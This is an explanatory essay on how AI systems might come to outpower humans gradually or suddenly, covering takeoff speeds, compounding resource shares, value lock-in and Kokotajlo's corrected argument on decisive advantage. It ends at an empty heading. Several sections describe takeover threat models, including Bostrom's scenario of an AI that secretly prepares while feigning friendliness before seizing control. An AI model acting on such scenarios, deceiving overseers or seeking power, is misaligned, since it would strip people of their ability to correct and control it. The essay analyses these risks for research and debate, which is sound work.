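# Long-run outcomes when AI systems outpower humans gradually

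## What it means for AI to outpower humans, suddenly or gradually

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to hold more economic, political and military power than people do. Researchers describe two broad ways this could happen. In one, a single AI system, or the project that built it, pulls so far ahead that it can quickly take control of the world. In the other, usually called gradual disempowerment, AI systems take on more and more of the work and decisions through which people steer events. People lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without a seizure of power or a single moment of handover. Either way, the long-run future might depend on what AI systems value.

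### Power as influence over outcomes

In this debate, power means the ability to influence outcomes. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has. Money, computing capacity, legal authority and weapons all give an agent more options. An AI system that can write a better battle plan than any general has a capability, but it has power only once somebody acts on its plans or it commands the forces itself.

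The sceptical essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that worries about catastrophe often confuse capability with power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people.) It uses the distinction to argue that there is no critical level of ability past which people can no longer stay in control, because a system's effects depend heavily on the surroundings that people design for it. This seems right for any one system, but it doesn't address the gradual case, in which competition gives millions of people a reason to hand AI systems a little more authority each year.

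AI researchers expect a long gap between when machines can do all human work and when businesses use them for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, cites a large 2023 survey. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. These dates deserve little weight, since the previous year's survey gave 2060 and 2164, and rewording a question can move an answer by more than a decade. But respondents clearly treated ability and adoption as separate events.

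One group can dominate another without any one member ruling the world. Carlsmith points out that no person or human institution governs the planet and people constantly compete with one another, yet chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. AI systems could dominate people in the same way, even if no single system were in charge and they often competed with one another. Carlsmith thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power their designers never meant them to have, and if those systems drove most scientific, technological and economic growth.

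He also calls the broader argument from chimpanzees to AI suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas people will design AI systems and choose where to use them.

The number of AI systems matters as much as how clever they are. A human expert takes years to train, and nobody can copy one. A company with one AI system that can do an accountant's job can run ten thousand copies as soon as it pays for the computers. Each copy may control very little, perhaps the payment of one supplier's invoices, but together they may decide where most of the money goes.

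Human power is collective in much the same way, which makes its loss hard to see. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no seat of authority and no stated objectives. Human goals emerge as billions of people and countless institutions interact. The paper therefore treats control at this scale as the collective capacity to set and reset goals. People can lose that capacity through a long series of local decisions to delegate, many of them sensible for the people making them.

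### Alignment

How much it matters that AI systems hold power depends on what they use it for. An AI system is aligned, in the narrow sense, when it tries to do what its developers or users intend. Carlsmith gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market. If it misjudges a share price while trying to make money, it has failed at its task but is still aligned. It is misaligned if it is pursuing some other aim, however skilfully it trades. Paul Christiano, an early researcher on training AI from human feedback, also requires, for what he calls intent alignment, that the system act on its best guess about what the person wants. A machine that happens to share its owner's preference for apples would not qualify unless it works out whether the owner would want apples or oranges.

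*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" more broadly, to mean how far any system satisfies what people want, and applies it to economies and states as well as software. Every AI system in a country could be aligned in the narrower sense, doing what its owner intends, while the economy as a whole served most people worse and worse. If the owners were few, the result would be power concentration, in which a few people keep control and everyone else loses it.

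### How fast, in what shape, and with whom in front

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers have called it fast, slow, hard, soft, sudden and gradual, often with more than one meaning in mind. Carlsmith separates these meanings. Most of the confusion comes from mixing up how long takeoff lasts, what shape it takes and how concentrated it is.

A takeoff's length is the calendar time it takes, which may be weeks or decades. Its shape depends on whether progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress, so a system that delivered fifty years' worth of gains in one step would be a fifty-year discontinuity. Such jumps are very rare in the history of technology, and the paper finds no convincing argument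 that AGI would bring a large one, though it treats the question as open. A takeoff is concentrated if one actor ends up with far more powerful AI systems than anybody else.

A takeoff can be fast without any jump. In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress in the model is smooth throughout. A fast takeoff also doesn't have to leave one project ahead of the others, if several advance at the same pace.

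Still, faster change makes some of the other outcomes more likely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines AI progress that feeds on itself. According to the paper, this acceleration is more likely in the near term in narrow abilities than in broad ones, and probably in tasks whose results are easy to verify. It could leave one company or government with capabilities vastly better than any rival's. Faster change may also harm workers more, as some economists think happened when Chinese imports hit American manufacturing.

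### What "slow" means

The best-known definition of a slow takeoff comes from Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* words the definition this way: world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Output that doubles in *n* years at a steady rate grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 each year, which gives the following rates.

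| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

So even in the slow case, the world economy would grow about six times as fast as it does now, and then much faster. Christiano's definition would count a takeoff as slow if world output doubled between the start of 2030 and the end of 2033 and doubled again during 2034, quadrupling in five years. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had sorted takeoffs by length alone. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. On his scale, many of Christiano's slow takeoffs would be moderate.

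AI Impacts looked for past cases in which the economy doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases, both ancient. Output seems to have doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. There may have been a similar break around the beginnings of agriculture, where the figures are very sparse. By this test, the world has already had a "fast" takeoff that lasted a thousand years, because the test measures how sharply growth speeds up and indicates almost nothing about how many years that takes.

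Raemon complains in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that newcomers, including policymakers, will hear "slow" and assume they have plenty of time. A smooth takeoff might well finish sooner than a sharp one, because AI would help build better AI from early on. It is clearer to use "fast" and "slow" for how long a takeoff lasts, and "sudden" and "continuous" for whether it happens in a jump or smoothly.

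World economic output is an imperfect measure of power. If AI systems gained power first in armed forces or in politics, people could lose the ability to change course before economic growth shifted much.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme form of concentration of power, in which one actor's lead in technology and other relevant areas is large enough to allow complete world domination. That actor could be a company, a state, a coalition or an AI system. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the threshold more precisely as having an effective answer to every move opponents could make.

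An actor can have such a lead and not use it. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested the United States just after the Second World War as an example, because it alone had atomic bombs. Another reader doubted that this lead was decisive. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it. If this doubt is sound, the United States did not meet the definition even when it alone had the most destructive weapon yet made.

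The holder of a decisive advantage could choose to set up a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise stayed out of sight.

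Bostrom also allows for singletons that nobody imposes. Advanced societies might all converge on the same values, or a moral code might spread because its followers favour one another. A singleton can therefore emerge slowly, without anyone gaining a decisive advantage. A world with several independent powers at the top is usually called multipolar. Such a world is not necessarily good for people, since all of those powers might be AI systems.

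### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people hold a shrinking share of influence, though they may be richer than ever. Suppose people control all of the world's income at first, and then their income doubles while world output grows twentyfold. They now have twice the income but control a tenth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose communities are marginal within the surrounding states.

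Absolute disempowerment means that people cannot reliably secure even their basic needs, even if the economy looks wealthy by the usual measures. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people at that stage to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence. They trace both relative and absolute disempowerment to institutions that no longer need human labour and thought. Their account, unlike Carlsmith's, does not require any AI system to seek power.

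Loss of influence is not always permanent. People constantly delegate authority to doctors, managers and elected governments, and keep ways to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term permanent disempowerment only when people have lost both meaningful influence and, for good, any realistic means of restoring it. The point of no return is the moment when prevention and reversal both become impossible. That moment could pass unnoticed, because parliaments and boards might keep their formal authority after it had stopped affecting outcomes. Carlsmith objects specifically to a loss of power that AI systems outside human control impose on people, and does not assume that people should always keep power.

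### How the two pictures developed

The fear of gradually becoming dependent on machines is older than the computer. In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler warned in *Darwin among the Machines*, published in a New Zealand newspaper, that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day.

The idea of a sudden takeover by one project caught on much later, largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and then through Bostrom's book. Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, an idea that machine learning has since made outdated. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay made him the leading gradualist, though he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

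Christiano mainly argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. Yudkowsky replies that near misses often change nothing. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of what makes a human brain work, but they have not built even a small part of a civilisation.

That dispute was about the pace of progress. Christiano's 2019 story of failure without a coup, and then Kulveit and colleagues' paper, turned attention to how people might lose influence even if progress stayed smooth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual accounts, lists Carlsmith among the writers who expect AI systems to seize control rapidly. This fits poorly with his 2021 report, where he says that serious risks can arise without a fast, discontinuous or concentrated takeoff. The critique's better point is that the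 gradualists' scenarios assume nothing interrupts AI progress.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues named two developments that should make planners drop the assumptions behind long timelines: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. As of December 2026, AI agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. People still own those companies, hold public office and command the armed forces.

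## Why AI values could decide the long-run future without a sudden jump

If people lost control of companies, public offices and armies one at a time over decades, AI systems would end up directing most of the world's resources, just as they would after a sudden takeover. If they kept that control for long enough, they would decide what those resources were used for.

The argument runs as follows.

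1. AI systems come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions.
2. What those systems aim at then affects where resources go.
3. The aims in force at that time persist.
4. Those aims therefore shape the long-run future.

The argument doesn't require a jump in capability or one system far ahead of the rest. Its first premise could come true over a weekend or a century. The argument also doesn't require the AI systems' aims to be bad. Aligned systems would pursue their users' aims, and those aims would persist. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

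### How machines' aims could come to matter

Paul Christiano gave early versions of this argument in two essays from 2014. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, he predicted that growth would speed up, that human wages would fall, and that human values would stop being the only ones shaping the future. He expected four-year periods with more change than the previous two hundred years, but he didn't think any of the three changes was likely to come in discrete jumps. For example, companies could already pursue goals in ways no individual could, and he expected automation to extend this ability continuously.

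People push the world consistently towards what they want. Someone who wants a building to stay up, for example, will keep repairing it. Asteroids, drifting continents and discarded bottles also change the world, but not consistently in any direction. Christiano infers that if people survive, the world should come to look roughly the way they want it to, because almost nothing else is steering it. Automated decision-making could become another influence that steers it.

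He uses PepsiCo as an example, writing that it would be surprising if the company held 30 percent of all resources and spent them on a mission that no human cared about. PepsiCo consists of people, and the law obliges them to act in the interest of other people. If software ran the company, chose its investments and designed its machines, those constraints could weaken. The company might still sell things people wanted while spending its profits on goals that no human valued.

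Close supervision would get harder as the AI workforce grew. Christiano imagines some of the world's seven billion people trying to manage the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers, and later seventy trillion. Even if everyone alive took part, each person would have to manage a thousand workers, and later ten thousand. People could appoint AI supervisors, but they would then depend on the supervisors' aims.

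Christiano called this third prediction more speculative than the others. He also thought coordination was more likely to prevent it than the others, since controlling machines' goals would be a much smaller sacrifice for society than giving up growth or automation. But he doubted that most people would try very hard, because he thought they cared little whether the future owners of resources shared their long-term values.

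Ben Garfinkel questions in an Effective Altruism Forum post whether human aims have steered history much. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states would grow and slavery become common. He guesses that human societies would have changed less than half as much between 10,000 BC and AD 1000 if technology and the economy had stood still. In his view, no generation really chooses the future while competition or random drift remains strong. If so, the aims of AI systems might matter less than the pressures on them.

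He does acknowledge that culture can persist. Europe has been mostly Christian, and the Middle East mostly Muslim, for more than a thousand years. He also acknowledges that humanity may get a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating strongly and then making some choices permanent. On this view, AI threatens an opportunity that people have never used. That seems a fairer description than "losing control", and it makes the third premise even more important, because the opportunity exists only if somebody's choices can last.

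### Why influence fades between human generations

*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) starts from a deliberately naive model in which existing resources produce future resources, and whoever controls resources also controls what they produce. The model treats values, rather than people, as controlling resources, because one person can serve several conflicting values. If everyone reinvests everything, a value that controls 1 percent of the world's resources has an expected share of 1 percent indefinitely. If some people spend part of what they have, their share shrinks until the most patient investors own nearly everything.

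In practice, the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. Christiano argues that this is because the most important resources are people, and nobody can own or design the next generation. He identifies four ways influence fades over time and argues that machine intelligence could stop each one.

| Why influence leaks away now | What could change when machines do the work |
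|---|---|
| Each generation only partly shares the values of the one before | Owners, or earlier AI systems, can set the values of new AI systems |
| Someone with 1% of the capital receives about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to wages | The same owner has about 1% of the machine workers and keeps what they earn |
| Governments tax large fortunes or redistribute them | AI systems may win political representation, which weakens the case for expecting redistribution away from their values |
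| Owners die, and their successors want somewhat different things | A manager can share its predecessor's values exactly and stay in the job indefinitely |

Some of these four changes are more likely than others. The second follows almost automatically once machines do nearly all the paid work. The third is a guess about politics, since a government could tax AI-run wealth heavily while giving AI systems no vote.

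The first is the hardest to judge, because it depends on someone having solved the alignment problem. If AI systems ended up with the wrong aims because nobody knew how to give an AI the right ones, they would face the same problem when they built their own successors. They would have some advantages, since software can copy itself exactly and later systems may understand minds much better than people do now. But a group of AI systems that only copied itself would fall behind groups that built something better.

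Christiano also considers whether luck would redistribute shares of wealth anyway. If accidents simply destroy wealth, they only lower the growth rate, so growth of 2 percent a year with losses of 1 percent becomes growth of 1 percent. If other people gain what one owner loses, then collecting those losses is itself a business, and someone who owns 1 percent of everything owns 1 percent of that business too.

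He called the result a "crystallization of influence", in which shares of influence become fixed. He thought this plausible but far from certain. He was most troubled that the same transition might first move much of the world's influence to machines with alien values, so that a bad distribution became permanent.

### How a small share compounds

A group's share of the world's resources rises if its resources grow even modestly faster than everyone else's. Suppose that investments return 30 percent a year. A bloc of AI systems owns 1 percent of the world's resources and reinvests all its returns, while everyone else reinvests two-thirds of their returns and lives on the rest. The bloc's resources then grow by 30 percent a year and everyone else's by 20 percent.

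Each year the ratio of the bloc's resources to everyone else's grows by a factor of 1.3/1.2, or about 1.083. The ratio starts at 1/99, so the two sides are equal after *t* years, where (1.3/1.2)^*t* = 99. That gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.3/1.2), or about 57 years.

| Year | AI bloc's share of resources |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 57 | 49% |
| 80 | 86% |
| 100 | 97% |

The bloc's share never rises by more than about two percentage points in a single year. Everyone else keeps getting richer too, and by year 57 they have more than 30,000 times what they started with. They therefore lose power only relative to the bloc, at least until it starts to outbid them for things they need. An increase that large is also a reason to doubt that such growth could last so long. If physical limits stopped growth after 40 years and the shares froze there, the bloc would hold a fifth of everything.

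The gap in growth rates matters far more than a head start. A bloc that began with 2 percent would draw level only about nine years sooner, because the ratio of its holdings to everyone else's doubles roughly every nine years. If everyone else grew by 25 percent a year instead of 20, the bloc would need about 117 years to catch up, and if they grew by 29 percent, it would need almost 600. So a single leap that doubled the bloc's holdings would matter less than a small growth advantage that it kept for decades. If people's own aligned AI systems invested as well as the bloc did, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies they could, the shares would stay the same.

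Speed determines how long people have to respond. After 20 years in this example, everyone else still outweighs the bloc by twenty to one. They can notice the trend, tax the bloc, correct its aims or bargain for a guaranteed share of future output. After 80 years the bloc outweighs them by six to one and has much less reason to agree to anything. If the process ran ten times as fast, the two sides would be level in under six years, about one parliamentary term, still without a jump. A large enough jump would eliminate the years in which people could bargain from strength, but a gradual shift leads to the same outcome if people do nothing during those years.

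### The technical case for lock-in

The compounding example tracks who holds resources and assumes that the bloc wants the same things in year 100 as in year 0. The bloc's original aims can shape the long-run future only if something preserves them. Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions persist for a very long time and nobody can change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. AGI could preserve detailed statements of many different values, and AGI-based institutions could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

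They call a feature of the world locked in if an observer would have been notably uncertain beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, but would see far fewer outcomes as likely afterwards. This is a little wider than the everyday sense of the word. A regime whose laws kept changing could count if the changes stayed within a narrow range. So could rulers who were free to change course but almost certainly never would.

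Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, restates an earlier mechanism for the case of a single dominant power that wants its constitution to last. That power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and enforce it. It then lets the AGI run the country, or builds military and police AI systems that defer to it. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. The working copies may change as they continue to learn, so from time to time somebody reloads the original to check whether the others still hold to their first goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

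The scheme doesn't require one power to rule the world. A country could use it at home and then hold a stable share of global power. Two countries could use it to bind each other to a treaty, if each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to know what they would do.

MacAskill also explains how temporary power could become permanent without any decisive moment. Suppose a world government can make itself fairly sure of lasting ten years. It uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". With a 95 percent chance of success in each round, the government would have about an even chance of getting through thirteen rounds, or more than 80,000 years. To last indefinitely, though, it would have to make failure less likely each round.

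MacAskill thinks values could last longer than anything in history has, because the main causes of past upheaval could end. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles. Digital rulers, unlike human ones, need not die. A civilisation may eventually run out of major inventions, which have upset old powers in the past. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that whoever first settled a star system could keep it from rivals.

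How likely this is remains a matter of judgement. MacAskill expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Part of his confidence comes from expecting explosive growth, in which even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage. The AGI-enforced constitution and the expanding periods of rule would work without such growth, but they might arrive much later, which would give more people time to resist them.

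Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Values may drift anyway

Robin Hanson disputes the third premise. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he reviews an earlier book by MacAskill and says it conflates two processes. In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the other, many competitors evolve until the fittest values become the most common. Hanson says immortality is nowhere near enough for the first process. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Individual people also change their values during their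 lives, and software "consistently rots" even though it never ages.

Hanson concludes that lock-in would need something like "foom", a scenario he considers unlikely, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else. If he is right, the argument that assumes no sudden jump fails at its third premise. AI systems might gain most of the power gradually, but no particular set of aims would last.

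His examples don't settle the matter. Nations and firms change largely because their members come and go, and Christiano expects machine intelligence to reduce that turnover. Software rots mostly because everything around it changes while the code stays the same, and an intelligent program could adapt its methods without giving up its aims. But the check that Finnveden and colleagues propose also has a weakness, because an original AI reloaded after a thousand years would have to judge successors far more capable than itself, in a world it had never seen.

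Values that are copied more exactly may still change sooner if the generations are short enough. If each human generation lasts thirty years and keeps 90 percent of whatever was distinctive in its parents' values, about 3 percent remains after a thousand years. If AI systems replace themselves every year and keep 99.9 percent each time, about 37 percent remains over the same period. If they keep only 99 percent each time, almost nothing remains, and their values have drifted further than the humans' did.

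Competition could make this worse. Checking that a successor shares one's aims takes time and computing power, and an AI bloc that cared little about its successors' aims could skip the checks. Suppose two blocs start out equal, and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other, which checks, grows by 29 percent. After 300 years, the bloc that checks would hold only about 9 percent of their combined resources. But skipping the checks could also slow a bloc's growth, because an AI whose aims shift unpredictably may waste much effort undoing its own earlier work. A dominant power could prevent this kind of competition, which is one reason lock-in seems more likely under a singleton than among many rivals.

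Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, argues that the usual worry about value drift in AI systems applies to human descendants too. Natural selection and culture will change them, and nobody can predict what they will want. If unpredictable values in a powerful successor would lead to disaster, then human successors would lead to disaster too. He responds to the objection that AI values may change faster by arguing that clock time matters less than how much the beings concerned experience. Another Forethought essay, on handing power to AI, similarly argues that values will shift dramatically over long periods in any case, so unfamiliar future values are not a drawback specific to AI rule.

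The best answer seems to be Garfinkel's, that human biology biases people strongly towards certain values and AI systems need not share those biases. An earlier post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias compared changes in values to a random walk, with "no obvious limit to how far values can drift". One reader pointed out that a random walk along a line always comes back to where it started, but in three or more dimensions it may never return. If biology limits how far human values can drift, they can still vary a great deal within that limit. Another reader noted that a software update could change an AI system's values overnight.

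Drift in AI values therefore weakens the argument less than it appears to. If AI systems held most of the power and their values kept changing, the values they had at the handover might not decide the future, but later AI values would. People would not regain their influence just because those values changed. A long period of drift would help people only if they kept enough power to reward some changes and resist others. Hanson thinks they might, since he doubts that all influence must come early.

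### Many futures fit the same description

Even someone who accepts all three premises still knows rather little about what to expect. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding points out that "a future dominated by AI" could describe very different scenarios. The AI in power might be advanced machine-learning software or emulations of human brains. Or people might stay in charge while improving their own brains with gene technology and implants, until most of their intelligence was artificial. In that last case, the values that lasted might belong to people who had never given up control.

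"Dominated" is just as vague. A democratic government is mostly in power in its country, while even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. AI systems might hold most of the seats in an elected government, or have power limited only by the laws of physics. Different arrangements could exist in different places, especially if civilisation spread so far through space that its parts lost contact with one another. The compounding example leaves out this variety because it treats the bloc as one owner with one set of aims. A bloc of many systems with conflicting aims could own 97 percent of everything and still not move the world in any one direction.

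Vinding's main criticism is that people concerned about AI sometimes move too quickly from "AI will dominate the future" to the conclusion that technical safety research aimed at a fast takeoff is the best thing to work on. AI could come to dominate over many decades or even centuries, and values could also become locked in during slow growth, so the stakes might be just as high in a slow scenario. He suggests that efforts to help might be more likely to succeed in that scenario and less likely to do accidental harm.

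Some people favour work on scenarios with a single dominant AI because influencing one system is easier than influencing thousands. Vinding answers that they would have to pick the system in advance and could easily pick the wrong one. When power is spread across many systems, laws, institutions and widely shared values can affect all of them at once. He also suggests saving money and building up a movement, so that people can act later when they know more. Waiting like this makes sense if the world is near the start of a 57-year process, but it could be a serious mistake if the same process takes six years.

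## How a decisive advantage can arise in a fast or a slow takeoff

A project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is large enough to take over the world if it tried. Others might have almost no time to respond to such a project, whereas they would have decades to respond to a bloc that gains a percentage point or two of the world's resources each year. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the best-known account of how one project could get this advantage, in which an AI begins to improve itself, its lead grows faster than rivals can copy its work, it becomes able to take control, and it chooses to do so. Writers usually set this story in a takeoff of days or weeks, but only part of it depends on speed. In 2019 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a slow takeoff could end the same way, though he later found a mistake in his argument.

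### Bostrom's route, step by step

*Superintelligence 8*, a later post from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarizes his scenario, in which researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself, until it contributes more to its own improvement than they do. This crossover could come in any kind of takeoff, because it requires only that AI do most of the work of improving AI, and that work might take a week or ten years. KatjaGrace points out that most improvements still come from the outside world before the crossover, which suggests that the outside world is advancing about as fast until then.

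Takeoff speed matters most once a project has a lead and rivals can copy its work. In Bostrom's historical examples, as summarized by KatjaGrace, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The size of the resulting advantage depends on how much progress happens in that time. If capability doubles every month, a project six months ahead is 64 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every year, a project with the same lead is only about 1.4 times as capable, and it would need a six-year lead to be 64 times as capable. A slow takeoff could still produce that gap if something held rivals back for six years, such as secrecy or regulations that favour the leader.

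The AI must then be able to take control. Bostrom lists six abilities that would help: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He calls an ability a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined. An AI with one superpower might gain the others, since an AI that is very good at AI research could build itself social skills. In his scenario, the AI first prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and then acts openly. This step requires a large lead rather than a fast takeoff, although a slow takeoff would make the plot harder to hide because the AI would have to keep it secret for longer.

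The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power, for much the same reason that Carlsmith gave about chimpanzees and mice. A superintelligence's power over people might be like an elephant's over a mouse. In the discussion under the post, one reader worried about an AI that trades shares so well that it gathers trillions of dollars. Another replied that people would close the stock markets before they let one trader win everything. Money gives an AI power only while people honour it, so an AI that was superhuman only at trading would probably fail to gain a decisive advantage.

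The last step, choosing to take over, requires no particular speed, except that a leader whose advantage is shrinking has to decide soon. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage to set up a singleton, a single authority over the whole world. A reader of KatjaGrace's post suggests one reason is that an AI that cared only about the expected size of its winnings might accept a gamble with even odds of world dominance or destruction. The United States would probably have refused such a gamble in 1945.

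### Why a small project struggles to outrun the world

In a dissent written for KatjaGrace's post, Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread through the whole world or, in wartime, stay within one country or coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it usually gains more by selling its technology than by keeping it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, a jump he thought conceivable but unlikely.

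A project with a larger budget needs a smaller jump. By the same arithmetic, one that spends a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase.

One reader objected that a project might not have to outproduce everyone, because it could defeat the main armies or steal what others made. Christiano replied that a firm that dominated the economy was more likely to have its property confiscated than to rob the world without serious consequences. He did allow that a small company could win without first outgrowing everyone if AI research capacity suddenly became most of what mattered. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then have 90 percent. The change would have to be fast and unexpected, since investors who saw it coming would bid up the price of those resources beforehand.

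### Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial era

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo starts with military history, and compares military strength using chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means that the stronger player wins about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have had that large a lead over the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships did the same to them. He thinks that if all of Germany in 1939 had travelled back to 1910, it could probably have beaten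 everyone. No country ever got thirty years ahead of the others, but one that did could have taken over the world.

If progress speeds up tenfold, thirty years' worth takes three years, and if it speeds up a hundredfold, it takes less than four months. Leads of three years or less are reasonably common in technology, so a leading AI project might already have one when takeoff begins.

The project would then have to keep its lead for a few years. Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to increase only a little, because the same kinds of people will work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. The leader also would not have to sell its discoveries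 to survive, since investors and parent companies were already covering AI companies' losses for years at a time. If rivals formed a coalition to share their research, a successful coalition would be another project that might win.

Kokotajlo's argument has several weaknesses. He says he is no historian, and the chess ratings are guesses. His example is a whole country thirty years ahead, with its army and factories, but his conclusion is about a project that may have neither. He also makes an arithmetic mistake. He imagines a leader whose advantage narrows to six months and equates this with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. Six months would equal at least thirty years only if progress were at least sixty times as fast as it was then.

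### The mistake

In 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that a project could easily keep its lead. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas the leader has and its rival lacks, and the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present position.

In one model, each project discovers ideas and either hoards them or lets everyone use them. A project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. Suppose the leader is 90 ideas ahead and its rival gains 30 ideas a year, which puts the rival three years behind. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and a 90-idea lead is only 0.3 years. The leader would have to be 900 ideas ahead to keep its three-year lead.

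Whether a project can get 900 ideas ahead depends on how many ideas are public. If every project keeps all its ideas private, each one's stock of ideas grows at the same percentage rate *g*. A leader with *L* ideas is then ln(*L*/*F*)/*g* years ahead of a follower with *F* ideas. The ratio of *L* to *F* stays constant, so the lead in years does too, even though the lead in ideas keeps growing. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate along the same ramp and stay three seconds apart while the distance between them increases.

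If most ideas are public, the leader and the follower both gain them at the same rate, so the leader's advantage grows slowly. Suppose the leader has 990 ideas and the follower has 900, and each gains 270 public ideas a year. Each also discovers new ideas in proportion to those it already has, 33 a year for the leader and 30 for the follower. The leader then pulls ahead by just three ideas a year, and at that rate its lead would take 270 years to grow from 90 ideas to 900.

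Kokotajlo concluded that a project that contributed only a small part of general progress would struggle to stay three years ahead throughout a slow takeoff. This would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century. But he thought a single company might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. His correction makes the concentration of research matter more than the length of a lead.

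### Whether power depends on ideas or on time

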